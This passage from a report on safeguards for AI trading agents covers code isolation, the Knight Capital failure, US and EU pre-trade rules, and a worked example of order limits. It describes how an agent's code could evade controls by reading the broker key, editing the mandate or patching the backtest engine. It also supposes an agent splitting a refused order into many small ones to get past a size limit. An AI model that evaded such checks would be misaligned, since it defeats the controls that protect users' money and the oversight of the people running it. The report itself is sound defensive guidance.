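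| Boundary cases | Number | Subsystem checks | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from backtests | 95 | Evidence for reported numbers | 252 |
| Order gate | 74 | Valuation | 193 |
| Checker for saved records | 46 | Data and factors | 137 |
| Calculation tool | 27 | Authority and audit | 126 |
| File access | 7 | Runtime and records | 83 |
| Portfolio snapshots | 1 | Checker for saved records | 21 |
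| **Total** | **250** | **Total** | **812** |

The testing method is good. For every boundary, the tests check both what it should allow and what it should block, so a gate that refused everything would fail. For orders, the tests count how many reached a simulated broker, which is better evidence than a message that an order was refused. About a fifth of the tests concern orders and authority.

However, the tests ran with network connections disabled and without a real broker. They can simulate a lost reply, but only in ways the programmers thought of. A real broker may reply late or fill part of an order. The 812 checks also come from a version of the code dated 13 October, a month older than the version in the boundary tests, and HKUDS changes the program almost daily.

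The tests also have little to do with the June vulnerabilities. The six boundaries that Wu and colleagues list don't include the one between web pages and the local server. Their example test for trading authority withdraws a mandate or halts trading, then confirms that no order goes out, but they don't mention testing a forged mandate. Three of the four vulnerabilities involved file paths, but only seven of the 250 boundary cases are about file access. Some of the subsystem checks also cover it.

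Passing security tests had given Vibe-Trading little protection before. On 5 June, HKUDS added automated tests for logins, file paths and requests from other websites. All four vulnerabilities were of these kinds, yet HKUDS fixed them only later that month, in version 0.1.10.

Wu and colleagues also ran four trials with a real model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It priced options twice and calculated a portfolio risk figure twice, and every saved number was correct. But the model could only read and write files and call a library of ready-made calculations. It had no access to a shell or broker and ran no code of its own, so the trials don't test what happens when generated code misbehaves.

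### Isolating the generated code

Vibe-Trading gives little information about keeping analysis code away from live trading permissions. Wu and colleagues describe their controls as rules inside the application, which apply on the routes it supports. They write that the operator must also isolate files, processes and credentials on the host if an agent has an unrestricted shell under the same operating-system account. They don't explain how to do this or test it. They limit the number of steps an agent may take, but describe no sandbox for the code it writes and no limits on that code's processor time, memory or network access.

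This is a large gap for an agent with a shell, because the gate can stop only the orders that pass through it. A script running under the same account as the gate may be able to read the broker key and contact the broker directly, or edit the mandate. The fixed backtest engine has a similar weakness if the strategy runs in the same Python process, because the strategy could replace the engine's functions, as the fake ccxt package replaced ccxt's.

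HKUDS checks generated strategies before loading them. The checks catch mistakes such as a missing function or the wrong type of result, and give the model a clear error message to work from. Like the code scan in SysTradeBench, they help with bugs but offer little protection against hostile code.

An operator can close most of the gap with the methods described earlier. The analysis code runs in a sandbox that has the price files but no network connection, broker key or mandate. The gate runs under a different account, or preferably on a different machine, and holds the key and the mandate. It accepts only short proposals that state the stock, direction, quantity and worst acceptable price. The user changes the mandate through a route the agent can't use, such as an approval on a phone.

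For someone with one laptop, a second user account is a reasonable start. The operating system will then block the analysis code from opening the gate's files, provided the file permissions are set correctly. A kernel flaw could still defeat this, so a separate machine is better for large sums.

These safeguards don't prevent bad trades. Under the mandate above, an agent misled by fabricated news could still lose money on ten orders a day until the end of December. A bug in the gate could also make it send an approved order many times, so the broker needs its own pre-trade controls.

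## Knight Capital: limits on orders that sit outside the sandbox

A program can do serious damage through a connection it is supposed to have. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The incident involved no AI and no attack on the firm.

### One server with old code

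The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), places the fault in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS contained a feature named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

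In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

When orders with this flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

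Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, Knight tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made Power Peg start on those servers too.

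A sandbox around SMARS would have made little difference, because the program used its connection to the exchanges, which any sandbox would have had to allow. It didn't read a password file or contact an unknown website, which a sandbox could have blocked.

### The checks Knight lacked

Knight checked orders mostly before they reached SMARS, its order router. Those checks covered the 212 sensible parent orders but not the millions of child orders that followed. The SEC found no adequate control on the orders leaving SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered it.

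SMARS had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price at the time the parent order arrived. But the limit didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212 parent orders.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the software that sent orders. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have ended the incident almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, and that lagged when trading was heavy.

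Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement of its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What the US rule requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is binding. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that isn't a full exchange), including those that pass this access on to customers, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains. These firms need pre-trade controls, checks that can refuse an order before it reaches the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to stop:

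- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, either individually or added up over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders that would break other trading rules

The rule sets no dollar amounts or share counts, so the broker chooses the limits. It must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

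The broker generally can't leave the controls to its customer. SEC staff allow a narrow exception for specific regulatory checks, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, but only if the customer is a broker-dealer, is better placed to run the checks, and isn't trading for its own account. A person with an agent on a laptop doesn't qualify. Keeping the controls with the broker is useful because even an agent that takes over the whole laptop can't change limits on the broker's own systems.

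The text of Rule 15c3-5 may soon change slightly. In June 2026, the SEC proposed scrapping some other rules on how brokers handle orders, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules that would need conforming amendments. Such amendments mainly remove references to deleted rules, so they shouldn't weaken the checks.

### What the EU regulation adds

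EU law covers more stages of algorithmic trading, from testing to shutdown. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) binds investment firms that trade by algorithm.

Firms must test whether an algorithm behaves as intended in an environment separate from live trading. A backtest sandbox like SysTradeBench's provides some of this separation, but firms must also test how the algorithm works with the trading venue's own systems. Test data has to stay out of live trading too. In October 2011, ten months before the Power Peg failure, Knight ran a weekend test with made-up data. One of its desks was still using that data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

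A designated person must authorise each new algorithm. Before it goes live, the firm must also limit the number of instruments it trades, its positions, the number of venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders. For an agent that has just finished the 500-stock pairs search, a cautious start might be two pairs, $500 per order and four orders a day.

Once the algorithm is trading, every order has to pass automatic limits on price, value and number of shares. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends to the market, including changes and cancellations. An execution throttle counts how often a strategy has repeated and, after a set number of repeats, switches the system off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle on SMARS could have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

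Some firms offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to a venue under the firm's identity. These orders must pass through the firm's controls even if the client has its own checks, and only the firm may change the limits.

The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. To cancel only some orders, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. An operator of trading agents needs the same records, because deleting an agent's sandbox stops its code but leaves its open orders at the broker. The kill function therefore has to work even when the sandbox is frozen or deleted.

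Cancelling orders can't undo completed trades. After the orders stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions and had to close them at a loss. A kill switch is most useful for orders still waiting for a certain price, but a runaway program that trades at the current price can do its damage before anyone uses the switch.

The UK has its own version of the European Commission's regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can amend the UK version, so a UK firm can't assume that the EU text still applies.

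### What regulators say about AI

The US rule and the EU regulation both apply to a firm's orders regardless of who or what wrote the code, though neither was written with language models in mind. Regulators have added non-binding guidance on AI.

The most detailed guidance is the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), which interprets "algorithmic trading" broadly. If a program chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, the trade counts as algorithmic even if a person approves it before it goes out. A firm therefore can't avoid the regulation by having an employee approve an agent's proposals. An agent that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided a person decides the details and the execution isn't algorithmic.

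ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting after changing an algorithm's decision rules, replacing a data feed or retraining a machine-learning model. It warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. An agent that rewrites its strategy every night would need new tests each time. It is more practical to keep the trading code fixed while the agent prepares the next version in a sandbox.

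ESMA also expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to add up the child orders so that their total can't exceed the parent. This recommendation is meant to catch loops and closely matches the failure at Knight. The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and can be dismissed. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders shouldn't be able to get around them by splitting a large order into small ones.

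In the US, FINRA's December 2025 report was its first annual oversight report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA has since said that firms are exploring agents that write and test software, and agents that devise strategies and execute trades. It also said that these observations create no new requirements and that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

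FINRA's next oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's suggested safeguards, which include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading systems. The last suggestion suits an agent that only does research, but a firm can't follow it for an agent whose purpose is to trade.

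| Document | Binding? | Main requirement or advice for agents' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, for US brokers and dealers with market access | Check every order before it reaches the market |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, for EU investment firms that trade by algorithm or provide direct electronic access | Test separately, limit orders, and be able to cancel them all |
| ESMA's briefing | No | Retest after significant changes, and add up child orders |
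| FINRA's 2027 report | No | Keep agents out of trading systems, log their activity, and be able to shut them down |

### People who run their own agents

Neither binding rule requires an individual who connects a personal agent to a brokerage account to test the agent, limit its orders or build a kill switch. Those duties fall on firms, and in the US on the firm with direct access to the exchange, which may not be the firm whose app the customer uses. The company that made the model has no duty under Rule 15c3-5 unless it is also a broker or dealer with market access.

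The broker's controls still apply to the individual's orders. These include a credit limit, which stops customers from spending money they don't have but may not stop an agent from putting all of a customer's money into one stock.

Robinhood (2026) tells customers that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents they connect, and that customers assume all the risk of the agents' orders. It limits agents to a dedicated account and lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap. The announcement doesn't specify whether disconnecting also cancels open orders, so customers may need to check for any that remain.

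Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists Public, SoFi and Coinbase among the companies that launched similar products between March and June 2026. In a letter to the SEC on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026), with five other members of Congress, asked whether using an outside agent changes a broker's obligations and whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and trade approvals. Some of the legal answers are already fairly clear, since Rule 15c3-5 has no exception for orders from an AI agent. It is less clear what a broker owes a customer whose agent makes a foolish trade within every limit.

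Agents that trade cryptocurrency may have even less protection. Rule 15c3-5 covers securities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that buys bitcoin on a cryptocurrency exchange. The user then depends on the exchange's own limits and on any trading mandate that a separate gate enforces.

### An order for 10,000 shares

Suppose an agent's script should put 0.8% of a $250,000 account into a $20 stock. That is $2,000, or 100 shares. But the script multiplies the account's value by 0.8 instead of 0.008, so it proposes 10,000 shares.

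The user has set up a gate with four limits outside the sandbox. The account has no other positions. The script submits an order to buy shares at up to $20.05 each.

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 shares per order | 10,000 shares | Refused |
| Price | Within 3% of the market price | 0.25% above | Passes |
| Exposure | $25,000, including open orders | $200,500 | Refused |
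| Rate | 10 orders a minute, then a pause until the user restarts trading | 1 order | Passes |

The order passes the price check because only the quantity is wrong, and it passes the rate check because it is a single order. A broker that checked only whether the customer could pay would accept it, since the account holds $250,000.

The exposure limit is needed even when the size limit refuses an order, because the agent may replace that order with many smaller ones. An agent that gets the error "maximum 500 shares" may try to complete the trade by sending 100 orders for 100 shares each, all of which pass the size and price checks. The rate limit stops the agent after ten orders, when it has bought up to 1,000 shares for about $20,000. If the user assumes the pause was a glitch and restarts trading, the exposure limit allows two more orders and refuses the next.

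This works only if the exposure check counts orders as soon as the gate sends them. If it counted only completed trades, a fast script could send many orders before the first purchase appeared in the account. Knight's position limits had this weakness, while the EU regulation requires firms to count every order immediately.

The gate could also add up the shares ordered in each stock over a day. With a daily limit of 500 shares, it would refuse the sixth small order. Comparing child orders with their parent, as ESMA recommends, would not catch the error, because the parent order is itself wrong and the 100 small orders add up to exactly the 10,000 shares the script asked for.

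The script could also get the quantity right but reverse the signal. If the strategy is to buy a stock after a sharp fall, a misplaced minus sign might make the script buy after a sharp rise instead. Its order for 100 shares at $20.05 would pass all four checks, and the broker would have no reason to refuse it either.

The backtest may not reveal the error if the minus sign is in the code that turns signals into live orders, because the backtest never runs that code. Comparing the agent's records with the broker's won't reveal it either, because the broker bought exactly what the agent ordered. The agent could repeat the mistake 12 times before reaching the exposure limit. If the shares then fell by 10%, the user would lose about $2,400.

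The limits keep this loss small but don't reveal the error. To find it, the user can run the backtest on prices from the first day of live trading and compare its trades with the agent's real orders. If the backtest sold where the agent bought, the user should stop the agent before the next trading day.
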